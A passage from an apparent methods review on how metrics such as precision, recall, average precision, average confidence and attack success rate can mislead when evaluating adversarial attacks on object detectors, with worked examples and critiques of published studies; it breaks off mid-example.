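*Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025), a study of automatic checkouts, finds mAP and mean average recall too limited for comparing different kinds of patch. For patches that alter the class, it adds a measure that counts a changed label as a single event, which requires both that the original object disappears and that the attacker's class appears.

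A box can also get worse without costing anything. Suppose an attack lowers the IoU of all 90 correct boxes from 0.9 to 0.6. At a threshold of 0.5 they remain true positives, and precision, recall and F1 all stay at 0.90. Oksuz and colleagues propose an error measure that does register the change. It charges 1 for each false positive and each false negative, and charges each correct box a fraction that grows as the box gets looser:

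LRP error = [Σ (1 − IoU) / (1 − t) + FP + FN] / (TP + FP + FN)

Here the sum runs over the correct boxes and t is the IoU threshold. An error of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst. In the example, the error rises from (18 + 20)/110 = 0.35 to (72 + 20)/110 = 0.84. The measure heavily penalizes boxes that many applications could still use, so it suits tasks where position matters, such as grasping.

### Pooled totals and rare classes

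Many attacks target a single class. Suppose a test set contains 900 people and 10 stop signs, and the detector finds 90 percent of each. An attack then makes the detector miss every stop sign without affecting its detection of people.

| Recall | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| People | 810/900 = 0.90 | 810/900 = 0.90 |
| Stop signs | 9/10 = 0.90 | 0/10 = 0 |
| Pooled over all objects | 819/910 = 0.90 | 810/910 = 0.89 |
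| Average of the two classes | 0.90 | 0.45 |

The pooled figure changes by one hundredth, which a reader could easily mistake for noise. The class average halves because each class counts equally, however few objects it contains.

Class averages reveal less about an attack on one class when there are many classes. The COCO benchmark has 80 classes. If the detector finds 90 percent of the objects in each and an attack erases one class entirely, average recall falls from 0.90 to 0.89, the same as the pooled recall with two classes. Ultralytics' *Reading Detection Metrics Honestly*, a course page on the same toolkit, similarly warns that an mAP of 0.83 can include a class at 0.40. A class average is also unstable when a class is small. With ten stop signs, one more miss lowers recall for that class by ten percentage points and the two-class average by five.

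The safest choice is to report the attacked class separately from the rest. *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (2025) physically tests attacks on detectors that find drones in spectrograms (pictures of radio signals). It reports one missed detection rate for the target drone and another for all other signals combined. The attack is meant to raise the first rate and keep the second low, and a pooled rate would mix the two.

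If the detector returns no stop sign boxes, precision for that class is 0/0, and the average across classes depends on how the evaluator treats that value. Entering it as 0 halves the two-class average from 0.90 to 0.45, while leaving the class out keeps the average at 0.90.

There are also two ways to average F1 across classes: taking the mean of the per-class F1 scores, or computing F1 from mean precision and mean recall. The results can differ widely. If one class has a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1, and another has the reverse, each has an F1 of 0.18, so the first method gives 0.18. Mean precision and mean recall are both 0.55, so the second gives 0.55. An attack that hides objects of one class and invents objects of another could produce this pattern. When a user asked for an overall F1, Ultralytics offered both calculations as good summaries, so a paper needs to state which one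 it used.

The documentation also compares class-averaged and pooled precision. For the YOLO26n model on COCO, class-averaged precision in the results table is 0.66, while pooled precision from the confusion matrix is 0.039. Most of the gap comes from the confidence threshold, because the matrix counts every box scoring above 0.001 and the table uses a much higher cut-off. When the evaluator discards boxes below 0.25 in both, class-averaged precision is 0.698 and pooled precision is 0.733.

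### Average precision depends on the order of the scores

Average precision (AP) depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay the same under an attack that makes the detector useless at the threshold where it runs. Suppose all 100 boxes in the clean example have scores between 0.5 and 0.95, and an attack halves every score. At a threshold of 0.5, recall drops from 0.90 to 0, while AP does not change. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) shows two detectors that draw the same boxes with different scores in the same order and get identical AP.

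If the software discards detections with confidence below 0.5 before it computes AP, though, AP falls to 0 as well. Raising the cut-off can also lower AP on clean images. Ultralytics reports that mAP@0.5:0.95 for YOLO26n on COCO falls from 0.402 to 0.336 when the cut-off rises from 0.001 to 0.25. A paper that used a low cut-off for the clean images and a high one for the attacked images would therefore report a drop even if the attack had no effect.

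Real attacks on confidence come close to this pattern. *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* tests heat-blocking patches that hide people from thermal cameras. The test set is about 120 pedestrians whom the detector found with the highest confidence, so AP on the clean images is 1.0. The new patch lowers AP on YOLOv3 only to 0.9104, although it pushes every pedestrian's score below 0.1 in the paper's example pictures. The paper attributes the small drop in AP to the patch mainly lowering scores while leaving the boxes where they were. It also notes that earlier papers often computed AP only from boxes with scores of at least 0.5, which can exaggerate the drop.

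The same patch design brought AP down to 0.2979 on RetinaNet and 0.2051 on Faster R-CNN. On those detectors, it must have removed many correct boxes, moved them, or pushed their scores below those of false boxes. AP can therefore fall sharply under a patch attack, even though it dropped only slightly on YOLOv3. The size of the drop depends on how the attack affects correct boxes relative to false ones.

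Average precision (AP) depends on the order of the scores, and few attacks lower every score equally. Suppose a detector finds two objects with correct boxes scored 0.9 and 0.8, and also outputs one false box scored 0.6. AP is 1.0. If an attack halves only the second score, to 0.4, the false box ranks above that correct box. Precision at full recall is then two out of three, and AP falls to 0.83. *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture* (2026) shows the same effect on a whole dataset without any attack. It adjusts scores to correct a bias against small objects, which leaves the order within each size group unchanged. But when small and large objects are ranked together, AP falls from 0.500 to 0.476, because the adjustment also raises the scores of false boxes. A patch worn by some of the people in a test set would reorder the scores in a similar way.

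AP can also stay the same when an attack adds invented objects. According to *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics*, false positives do not lower AP if their scores are below that of the last correct detection. Suppose the 10 original false boxes in the worked example rank below all 90 correct ones, which gives a clean AP of 0.90. If the 200 invented boxes rank lower still, AP stays at 0.90. If they rank above every correct box, precision never exceeds 90/290 = 0.31, and AP falls to 0.28. If all these boxes pass the confidence threshold, precision is 0.30, recall is 0.90 and F1 is 0.45 in both cases. AP therefore adds information about the order of the boxes, while precision at a stated threshold reflects the false alarms an operator would face.

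Even AP and F1 together may not identify the kind of failure. Oksuz and colleagues construct one detector that finds half the objects with no false boxes and another that finds every object but adds a near-duplicate box to each. Both detectors have an AP of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. A vanishing attack could produce the first output, and a fabrication attack could produce the second.

### Choosing the threshold again after the attack

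Precision and recall need a confidence threshold, which evaluation software may choose automatically, often by picking the one with the highest F1. *A Systematic Literature Review of You Only Look Once Architectures*, which covers YOLO detectors in healthcare, says researchers commonly calculate F1 over a range of thresholds and report the maximum.

For a detector on ordinary images, this is a reasonable summary. It becomes misleading when the software chooses the threshold again on the attacked images. If the best threshold on the clean images was 0.5, the attack that halves every score moves it to 0.25, where precision, recall and F1 are all 0.90 again. The report would show no effect, although a detector running at 0.5 would find nothing in the attacked images.

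Changing the confidence threshold can also hide some fabrication attacks. Suppose the 90 correct boxes score above 0.7 and the 200 invented ones score 0.6. At a threshold of 0.5, precision is 0.30. If the software raises the threshold to 0.65, all the invented boxes drop out and precision returns to at least 0.90. An attack that stops the detector from producing candidate boxes still shows in the metrics, because a new threshold cannot restore those boxes.

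The new F1 cannot be lower than F1 at the old threshold on the same images, because the old threshold is one of the candidates. It is the best F1 an operator could get by adjusting the threshold if they knew the correct answers, which nobody does during an attack. It is still useful as a second result because it shows how much of the damage a better threshold could undo.

The Ultralytics toolkit chooses the confidence threshold again each time it runs validation. According to its documentation, it reports precision and recall at the threshold that maximises F1, after averaging the curve over classes and smoothing it, with boxes matched at an IoU of 0.50. For YOLO26n on COCO, this threshold is about 0.20. A user can pass a confidence value to the validation command, but this does not set the threshold used for precision and recall. It only removes lower-scoring boxes beforehand, which shifts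 the results if the value is close to the chosen threshold or above it. Validating once on clean images and once on attacked images will therefore usually compare results at two different thresholds.

The toolkit's course page reports results for a model validated on four images containing ten people. At a confidence threshold of 0.10, precision for people is 0.63 and recall is 0.80. At 0.25, the toolkit's default for prediction, precision is 1.00 and recall is 0.54. Four images are far too few to judge the model, but the example shows that raising the threshold by only 0.15 can increase precision and reduce recall in the same way as a vanishing attack.

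Measurements on patches suggest effects of a similar size. When Liang and colleagues tested RT-DETRv2 at a threshold of 0.5, their patches had an attack success rate of 61.9 percent, compared with 34.7 percent at 0.1. For YOLO26s, the rate fell from 65.3 to 40.7 percent. If the software lowered the threshold that far for the attacked images, it would hide more than a third of the successes, though it probably wouldn't go that far if doing so admitted many false boxes.

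The threshold with the highest average F1 should move most when an attack affects many classes. If an attack lowers only the scores of stop signs, and the test set has 80 classes, the other 79 largely determine the threshold. Recall for stop signs then falls about as much as it would at a fixed threshold. Even on clean images, a single threshold doesn't suit every class, since Oksuz and colleagues found that the best threshold differs considerably between classes.

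To avoid the problem, an evaluator can choose the threshold on clean images and keep it for the attacked ones. Ultralytics recommends choosing a threshold that meets a target, such as a precision of at least 0.95 or a recall of at least 0.80. Its toolkit stores precision and recall at every threshold, so an evaluator can compare both runs at the same one. The drone study more simply fixes the threshold at 0.4, so its missed detection rate is measured at a setting an operator could use.

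### Precision and recall in published attacks

Attack papers more often report mAP or an attack success rate. Of the four earlier evaluations of attacks on detectors whose metrics Nguyen and colleagues list, three used mAP, and the fourth used ASR and the false negative rate. None is listed as using precision or F1. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* includes the increase in false detections among its common measures, separately from the share of objects that disappear.

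*Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives precision and recall for six detectors before and after an attack. The attack uses electromagnetic interference to put translucent coloured bands across the camera's picture. The test used 93 street scenes, shown on a screen in front of the camera, with labels for people, traffic lights and four kinds of vehicle. The paper doesn't give F1, so the F1 values below are calculated from its precision and recall.

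| Detector | Precision, clean → attacked | Recall, clean → attacked | F1, clean → attacked | mAP@0.5, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5nu | 0.753 → 0.628 | 0.719 → 0.513 | 0.74 → 0.56 | 0.775 → 0.632 |
| YOLO11n | 0.784 → 0.678 | 0.709 → 0.550 | 0.74 → 0.61 | 0.774 → 0.647 |
| YOLOv10n | 0.745 → 0.667 | 0.774 → 0.607 | 0.76 → 0.64 | 0.820 → 0.672 |
| YOLOv8n | 0.736 → 0.810 | 0.750 → 0.555 | 0.74 → 0.66 | 0.797 → 0.684 |
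| Faster R-CNN | 0.501 → 0.492 | 0.742 → 0.735 | 0.60 → 0.59 | 0.832 → 0.793 |
| DETR | 0.307 → 0.284 | 0.745 → 0.702 | 0.43 → 0.40 | 0.724 → 0.657 |

YOLOv8n follows the vanishing pattern, with higher precision and lower recall. If the figures pool all classes, correct boxes per 100 real objects fell from 75 to about 56, and false boxes fell from about 27 to 13. Zhang and colleagues describe the trends for the YOLO models as similar, which overlooks this rise in precision.

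On the same assumption, YOLOv5nu's correct boxes, by contrast, fell from 72 to 51 per 100 objects while its false boxes rose from about 24 to 30. The extra false boxes could be detections where there is no object, or they could be some of the lost objects with a wrong label or a badly placed box, each counted as both a false box and a missed object. Precision and recall cannot distinguish between these explanations.

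The paper gives no confidence threshold for its YOLOv8n precision and recall figures. If they come from the Ultralytics validation report, the software chose a separate threshold for each run. A higher threshold on the attacked images would by itself raise precision and lower recall, so part of the change may come from the threshold rather than the attack. The fall in mAP@0.5 from 0.797 to 0.684 does not depend on the chosen threshold, so it confirms that the attack made the detector less accurate.

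Faster R-CNN's precision, recall and F1 barely change under attack, but its mAP@0.5 falls by 0.039 and its mAP@0.5:0.95 by 0.064. The clean results may help explain the difference, since their mAP@0.5 (0.832) is higher than their recall (0.742). AP cannot exceed the highest recall on its curve, because precision is never above 1. Unless the paper averaged classes differently for the two metrics, the mAP calculation must have included correct boxes that the recall figure left out. The attack may have affected mostly those low-scoring boxes. It may also have made some boxes fit their objects less closely without pushing their IoU below 0.5.

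*Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation* (2025) shows why average precision and precision need separate names. Its text reports that a patch reduced the "precision" of YOLOv5-N from 99 to 30.9 percent, but its table lists those figures as average precision. As ordinary precision, 30.9 percent would mean that about seven boxes in ten were false. The table puts recall under attack at 35.7 percent (the text gives 42.7, which belongs to another model). If 35.7 percent is the highest recall on the curve, average precision could not have exceeded it, and precision averaged 30.9/35.7, or 87 percent, over the recall levels the detector reached. In that case, most of the remaining boxes were correct, and the patch's main effect was to make the detector miss ships.

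False positives per image are another alternative to precision. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* reports 1.021 false positives per image under attack and a false negative rate of 0.413, so recall was 0.587. The equivalent precision depends on the number of targets per image. With one target it would be 0.587/(0.587 + 1.021) = 0.37, and with ten it would be 0.85. False positives per image are more useful for estimating an operator's workload, and precision is more useful for judging how far to trust any single box.

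Some studies report F1 only for clean images. *AutoDetect* (2025), which examines a backdoor attack on detectors of military and civilian vehicles, reports mean F1 on the clean test set and ASR on the version with the attacker's trigger. This F1 shows whether the tampered detector still performs normally without the trigger, which matters because a visible loss of accuracy could reveal the backdoor. It corresponds to the first row of the worked table and does not measure false alarms or missed vehicles when the trigger is present.

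## What average confidence shows under attack

If an attack lowers a pedestrian's score from 0.9 to 0.55, precision, recall and F1 stay the same at a confidence threshold of 0.5. Average confidence reflects the drop, which is why many attack papers report it. But the term refers to several calculations, and the same attack can raise one while lowering another.

### Three averages with the same name

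- **Survivors' mean:** the mean score of the boxes that pass the confidence threshold.
- **Mean with misses as zero:** the mean over the objects the detector found in the clean images, with a score of 0 for each one it no longer reports.
- **Mean target score:** the mean, over all targets, of the highest score among the boxes close to each target. Closeness can be a distance or an overlap. *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection* (2023) uses the highest score for a class among boxes that meet an IoU condition.

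Suppose a detector finds ten objects in the clean images, five with a score of 0.9 and five with 0.6. All three averages are 0.75. An attack lowers the stronger five to 0.85 and the weaker five to 0.3, so at a threshold of 0.5 the detector no longer reports the weaker five.

| Average | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors' mean | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Mean with misses as zero | 0.75 | 0.425 |
| Mean target score, including boxes below the threshold | 0.75 | 0.575 |

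The attack lowered every score and hid half the objects, but the mean confidence of the remaining detections rose because the lowest-scoring detections dropped out of the average first. This mean cannot fall below the confidence threshold, however strong the attack is, and it is undefined when no boxes remain.

The other two averages differ in how they treat the five lost objects. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) points out that an object the detector fails to identify has no confidence score, so counting it as zero is a convention. But *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* notes that a box whose score falls below the threshold still exists inside the detector. An evaluator with access to that box can use its real score.

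Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, give enough detail to calculate all three. They digitally added patches to pictures of five objects, using one attack against YOLOv3 and a related one against Faster R-CNN. These are the scores with the patches in place:

| Detector | Car | Stop sign | Bottle | Cup | Potted plant | Mean |
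|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

Biton and colleagues keep the low scores, so their average is a mean target score. At a threshold of 0.5, YOLOv3 loses the cup and the plant. The mean over the three objects it still detects is 0.76, and the mean with misses counted as zero is 0.46, compared with the published 0.55. Faster R-CNN loses nothing at that threshold. The paper also combines the two detectors into one average, which falls from 0.97 to 0.66. This combined figure doesn't show that YOLOv3 lost two of the five objects while Faster R-CNN lost none.

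Percentage reductions add another choice. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, calculate the relative drop for each originally detected object and then average the drops:

AORR = mean of (clean score − attacked score) / clean score

AORR stands for average objectness reduction rate, and objectness is YOLOv3's score for whether a box contains any object. For printed patches, Woo and Lee instead divide the mean score over all frames with the patch by the mean over all frames without it, because no two real aerial frames match closely enough to compare object by object. In the ten-object example, with misses counted as zero, AORR is 53 percent, while the ratio of means gives a reduction of 43 percent for the same scores. AORR is higher because a weak detection that disappears counts as much as a strong one.

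### A large drop with no missed objects

Suppose an attack lowers the scores of ten objects from 0.9 to 0.55 without moving their boxes. Every version of the average falls by 0.35, or 39 percent. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector still reports all ten objects, and the attack success rate (ASR) is 0.

The drop still matters because each object was 0.4 above the threshold and is now only 0.05 above it, so fog or a slightly greater distance may be enough to make the detector miss it. If successive versions of an attack all have an ASR of 0, a falling average shows that the later ones are closer to succeeding. A defender can also use the average to compare defences before any of them fails.

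The drop in average confidence shows a smaller margin, but it does not establish that the detector missed anything or that it would miss something in fog, which would need a test in fog. The average also does not show how the margin varies between objects. Two objects at 0.95 and eight at 0.45 also average 0.55, but the detector then misses 80 percent of the objects.

The mean does set limits on the ASR. If the mean score over all targets is m and the confidence threshold is t, then:

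share of targets still detected ≤ m / t

share of targets still detected ≥ (m − t) / (1 − t)

The first limit holds because each detected target contributes at least t to the mean. The second holds because each detected target contributes at most 1 and each missed one less than t. At a threshold of 0.5, a mean of 0.14 means that the detector misses at least 72 percent of the targets. A mean of 0.55 means only that it finds at least 10 percent, so a mean near the threshold is a very poor guide to the attack's success.

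*ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) uses average confidence as its main measure for a defence that helps detectors find cars in aerial images. The paper averages over all labelled cars, including those the detector missed in the clean images, but does not state what score a car with no box receives. The figure is therefore either a mean with misses as zero or a mean target score. It cannot be a survivors' mean, because a printed patch lowered it to 0.01 on an undefended YOLOv3, far below the usual threshold of 0.5.

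Under a patch designed against it, the ARMOR detector had an average confidence of 0.62. An ordinary detector trained on the same street images, and several defences added to that detector, averaged 0.14 to 0.30 under a patch designed against the ordinary detector, not against each defence. Wang and colleagues present 0.62 as a sign that ARMOR still detects the cars, but that mean guarantees only that at least 24 percent of them reached the threshold of 0.5. The standard deviation was 0.20, so if the scores followed a bell curve, about 27 percent of the cars would be below the threshold. ARMOR is probably much better than the alternatives, since even a mean of 0.30 implies that at least 40 percent of the cars fell below the threshold, but a count of missed cars would have shown how much better.

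Part of a drop in confidence may also come from covering some of the object, whatever the patch's pattern. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, a random patch on a car's roof reduced objectness by 29 percent, compared with 73 percent for a patch designed to mislead the detector. Without the random patch as a control, a reader would attribute the whole 73 percent to the adversarial pattern.

### What the average leaves out

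False boxes elsewhere in the image do not affect an average taken over real objects. Wang and colleagues compared partial versions of their defence under attack. A detector trained with weather effects had an average confidence of 0.14 but an AP of 0.95. Another, whose training also included random patches and blacked-out backgrounds, had an average confidence of 0.59 but an AP of 0.30. The second detector produced many false boxes. The first gave most cars very low scores but still ranked them above nearly everything else. At a threshold of 0.5, the first would miss at least 72 percent of the cars. Neither measure alone is enough to choose between the two detectors.

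The survivors' mean includes false boxes, which can raise it. If the attack in the ten-object example also added ten false boxes with scores of 0.95, the survivors' mean would rise from 0.85 to 0.92. A fabrication attack could therefore make a detector look more confident even though most of its boxes were wrong.

Detections of the wrong class can also raise the average. *Out-of-the-box* (2025) shows an attacked picture of a car in which YOLO reports two trucks, with scores of 0.345 and 0.312, and a car, with 0.269. The highest score near the target is 0.345 if any class counts and 0.269 if only cars count. In another attacked version of the picture, YOLO reports only a truck, at 0.417, so the score is 0.417 if any class counts and 0 if only cars count. Objectness has the same weakness, because it can stay high when YOLO labels a car as a truck.

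Woo and Lee's results show that score reduction (AORR) and mAP can lead to opposite conclusions about the same patches. They placed patches on the car's roof, around the car, or on two sides of it, and designed each patch both with and without simulated weather. A stronger attack produces a lower mAP and a higher AORR. Without a patch, the mAP was 56.2 percent.

| Patch position | mAP, designed without weather | mAP, designed with weather | AORR, designed without weather | AORR, designed with weather |
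|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 6.0% | 4.1% | 72.6% | 53.8% |
| Around the car | 7.5% | 4.9% | 85.5% | 79.4% |
| Two sides | 10.9% | 5.5% | 67.4% | 66.5% |

Simulated weather made the patches weaker in all three positions when measured by AORR, but stronger in all three when measured by mAP. The same disagreement appears when the test images contain weather effects. Woo and Lee conclude that simulated weather did not help, but only the AORR results support this. They prefer AORR because it measures the signal that the patches were designed to suppress, while mAP also depends on thresholds, NMS and box positions. AORR is therefore a good check on whether the design process worked. But a deployed detector also uses a threshold and NMS, and its boxes have to be in the right place, so mAP is closer to what a user would experience.

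Average confidence cannot be calculated for models that return boxes without scores, such as the vision-language models tested by Liang and colleagues. Giving every returned box a score of 1 would only turn the average into a detection rate.

### Why scores are not comparable between detectors

A score of 0.8 can mean different things coming from different detectors. A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. For example, if a well-calibrated model makes 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.9, then 90 of them are correct (*Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, a 2021 survey of AI safety methods). Modern detectors are usually not well calibrated, according to *Do We Still Need Non-Maximum Suppression?* (2023). In neural networks that classify images, the typical error is overconfidence, meaning that their scores are higher than their accuracy justifies (*Uncertainty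 Calibration and its Application to Object Detection*, 2023).

The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). For a detector, the evaluator sorts the n predicted boxes into groups with similar scores and compares each group's average score with its precision:

ECE = Σ (boxes in group / n) × |precision of group − average score of group|

An ECE of 0 means that scores and precision agree in every group. Calibration error can also differ between kinds of object within one detector. *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (2021) examines scores that are systematically off depending on the predicted box. Average confidence over small, distant people may therefore not be comparable with average confidence over large, close people.

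Poor calibration affects how large an attack's effect appears. Suppose two detectors draw identical boxes, but the second reports the square root of the first one's scores. An attack that lowers the first detector's scores from 0.81 to 0.36, a 56 percent reduction, lowers the second's from 0.9 to 0.6, a 33 percent reduction. The second detector looks more robust even though both have the same AP and report the same boxes at thresholds of 0.25 and 0.5 respectively. Dividing by the clean score therefore does not make score reductions comparable across detectors.

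In Wang and colleagues' results, YOLOv3 gave cars an average score of 0.96 on clean images, while the much smaller YOLOv11n, trained on the same street images, gave them 0.66. A patch made for an undefended YOLOv3 lowered these averages to 0.36 and 0.55. The larger drop for YOLOv3 is expected because the patch was made for it. But without a count of missed cars, we can't tell how much of the 0.30 gap on clean images comes from YOLOv11n missing more cars and how much comes from it giving lower scores to the cars it detects.

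Recalibrating both detectors on clean images would help compare them on clean images, but the calibration may not hold under attack. In the example where ten scores fall from 0.9 to 0.55, all ten boxes are still correct, so boxes with a score of 0.55 now have a precision of 100 percent.

### Target scores and success rates for the same objects

In *AdvMTO*, Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) report both score reduction and ASR for the same attacked objects. They digitally inserted a traffic cone into recorded drives from the nuScenes dataset and altered its colours, its shape or both to hide it from three detectors that locate objects in 3D. Two of the detectors, BEVFusion and DeepInteraction, combine cameras with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The third, BEVFormer, uses only cameras.

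The target score is the highest traffic-cone confidence among detections centred within 1 metre of the inserted cone, or 0 if there are none. The score excludes detections of other classes, but a detection of a real cone within that distance would count as the target.

The test began with 450 placements, three in each of 150 scenes. Cui and colleagues kept only the 181 placements, or 40 percent, where all three detectors gave the unaltered cone a score of at least 0.3. The detectors therefore share one test set, but it leaves out the other 60 percent of placements.

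An attack succeeds if it lowers the target score below 0.3. For comparison, the table includes Cui and colleagues' adaptation of MSF-ADV, an earlier method that changes only the cone's shape.

| Detector | Change to the cone | Mean target score, clean → attacked | Reduction | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | Shape (MSF-ADV) | 0.473 → 0.472 | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| BEVFusion | Colour | 0.443 → 0.368 | 17.1% | 22.9% |
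| BEVFusion | Shape | 0.443 → 0.243 | 45.1% | 60.2% |
| BEVFusion | Colour and shape | 0.443 → 0.180 | 59.4% | 80.7% |
| DeepInteraction | Shape (MSF-ADV) | 0.462 → 0.185 | 59.9% | 72.5% |
| DeepInteraction | Shape | 0.543 → 0.338 | 37.7% | 33.8% |
| DeepInteraction | Colour | 0.543 → 0.028 | 94.8% | 100% |
| DeepInteraction | Colour and shape | 0.543 → 0.017 | 97.0% | 100% |
| BEVFormer | Shape (MSF-ADV) | 0.777 → 0.423 | 45.5% | 41.9% |
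| BEVFormer | Colour | 0.793 → 0.103 | 87.0% | 85.5% |

For each detector, a larger reduction in average confidence comes with a higher ASR, until the ASR reaches 100 percent. But similar reductions can come with different ASRs on different detectors. A reduction of about 45 percent corresponds to an ASR of 60.2 percent on BEVFusion and 41.9 percent on BEVFormer. BEVFusion's clean scores average 0.14 above the threshold, so a smaller drop is enough to push a cone's score below it.

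The average score under attack is no better a guide to how often a model misses the cone. BEVFormer's mean of 0.423 under MSF-ADV is higher than BEVFusion's 0.368 under the colour attack, yet BEVFormer misses the cone almost twice as often. Its scores must vary widely. If the missed cones scored close to 0, the others averaged about 0.73, not far below the clean mean of 0.777, so MSF-ADV may have prevented detection in some placements and barely lowered the score in others.

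The means and the success rates also cover different sets of placements. Cui and colleagues average the scores over all 181 placements, giving each scene equal weight. For the ASR in this table, they count individual placements, and only those where MSF-ADV's unaltered cone also scores at least 0.3, leaving 142 for DeepInteraction, 166 for BEVFusion and 179 for BEVFormer. The same colour attack on BEVFusion has an ASR of 22.9 percent over these 166 placements, but 21.1 percent over 142 in another comparison, where the second cone is a different digital model.

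That second comparison also reverses a ranking. Cui and colleagues made two models of the cone, one from flat discs (2DGS) and one from three-dimensional blobs (3DGS), and altered the colours of each. On BEVFusion, the 3DGS cone had the lower attacked score, 0.346 compared with 0.368, but also the lower ASR, 13.4 percent compared with 21.1. The 95 percent interval for the difference in scores just includes zero, so the two cones may not differ in average score. The 2DGS cone had a higher clean score and a slightly larger relative reduction, so it was the stronger attack by both ASR and relative reduction.

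Changing how the sensor is simulated can increase the score drop while lowering ASR. BEVFusion combines the current lidar sweep with nine earlier ones, and Cui and colleagues tried three ways of inserting the cone. Inserting it only into the current sweep gave a score drop of 0.136 and an ASR of 77.9 percent. Copying the cone's points from the current sweep into the earlier ones gave a slightly larger drop, 0.149, but an ASR of only 58.6 percent. Simulating each sweep separately gave a drop of 0.263 and an ASR of 82.3 percent. All three success rates use the 181 placements that passed screening with separately simulated sweeps. When the cone was only in the current sweep, its mean score without an attack was already down to 0.327, so the 77.9 percent probably includes cones that BEVFusion would have missed anyway.

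## How published attack papers differ in counting success

In the traffic-cone study, Cui and colleagues kept the same rule for a success, but the success rates changed with the placements they counted. Different papers also use different rules. Two literature reviews conclude that readers cannot directly compare success rates from different papers.

### What two reviews found

Nguyen and colleagues left out the fooling rate because papers define success differently. Their review also lists other obstacles to comparison. Some papers test on a full dataset, others on a subset or on private images. Some attacks target every class and others only one. Several methods query the detector 5,000 to 100,000 times, while Nguyen and colleagues allow 10 queries by default. Two tests of the same detector can start from different mAP values because software frameworks supply different trained weights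 and sometimes update them.

Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in the survey part of *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, where they call success "a subjective matter" that authors often adapt to the attack they are studying. Their table of recent attacks gives a success rate as the only measure of effect for at least five methods, including a mislabelling attack called EBAD. For OSFD, an attack meant to cause errors of any kind, the table lists only mAP. The table therefore has no common measure for comparing the damage done by EBAD and OSFD.

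Attack strength is also hard to match across papers. Researchers usually limit how much an invisible attack may change any pixel value, and many write this limit as ε. According to Winter and colleagues, ε is the total limit in EBAD but only the limit for each step in context-aware transfer attacks, and OSFD with ε = 5 changed pixels by up to 7. *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* gives total limits of 10, 20 and 30 separately, but anyone who matched papers by ε alone would compare attacks of different strengths.

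The two reviews define "false positive rate" differently. Nguyen and colleagues use true negatives in their definition, while Winter and colleagues divide false positives by all predicted boxes, which gives 1 minus precision.

### The rules side by side

The context-aware paper studies mislabelling. Its attack picks one victim object and a wrong label for it, and succeeds if the detector outputs that label with an IoU above 0.3. Winter and colleagues describe the same rule for EBAD.

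*To Make Yourself Invisible with Adversarial Semantic Contours* measures vanishing attacks by successful detection rate, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. A detection counts as successful if the detector returns a box with an IoU above 0.5 and a score above a threshold set for that detector. *DPAttack* (Wu, Dai and Xia, 2020) also studies vanishing attacks, but counts an attack as successful only if it suppresses every box in the image.

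ShiftAttack aims to leave a badly placed box on the object. According to Winter and colleagues, the attack succeeds on an object if the object has no true positive but has a false positive with the correct label and a "valid" IoU. They don't specify which IoU values are valid.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Impacts of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Object Detection*, used interference to put coloured strips across a camera's pictures. They took photos in pairs, with and without the interference, and counted a pair as a success if the interference made the detector miss at least one object or report one that wasn't there.

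| Attack | Unit | Reference | IoU threshold | Confidence rule | Class rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-aware transfer | Victim object | Victim object, source of its box not given | Above 0.3 | Not given | Attacker's label must be present |
| Adversarial Semantic Contours | Target object | Target object, apparently from labels | Above 0.5 | 0.3 for two detectors, 0.5 for seven | None stated |
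| ShiftAttack, as Winter and colleagues describe it | Object | Labelled object | "Valid", no value | Not given | False box must have the correct label |
| DPAttack | Image | Detector's boxes on the clean image | None | Score threshold, no value | None, any box counts |
| Electromagnetic injection | Image pair | Labels from at least three people, by majority vote | Not given | Not given | Errors counted within four classes |

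The semantic-contours paper does not say where its reference boxes come from, but its detection rates on clean images are mostly below 100 percent. They would all be 100 percent if the reference boxes were the detections on clean images. *Adversarial Semantic Contour for Object Detection* (2021), an earlier paper on the same attack, counts images instead of objects, but the two counts are the same when each image has one target.

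If a paper reports the detection rate without an attack, readers can separate the attack's effect from targets the detector would have missed anyway. On driving images from the BDD100K dataset, YOLOv3 found 83.1 percent of the targets without an attack and 21.7 percent with a square patch. The patch therefore reduced detections by 73.9 percent, although YOLOv3 missed 78.3 percent of the targets under attack.

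The paper uses a threshold of 0.3 for DAB-DETR and Deformable DETR, but 0.5 for the original DETR, and finds the original hardest to attack. With the fixed-contour attack on people, DETR still detected 25.3 percent of the targets, DAB-DETR 4.0 percent and Deformable DETR 2.6 percent. The different thresholds cannot explain this order, because raising the threshold to 0.5 for the two newer detectors could only lower their detection rates further.

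### One relabelled person under each rule

Suppose an image shows one person, and the detector's box on the clean image fits the person exactly. The attacker wants the detector to report a dog. Under attack, the detector returns one box, labelled "dog", with a score of 0.9 and an IoU of 0.4 with the person.

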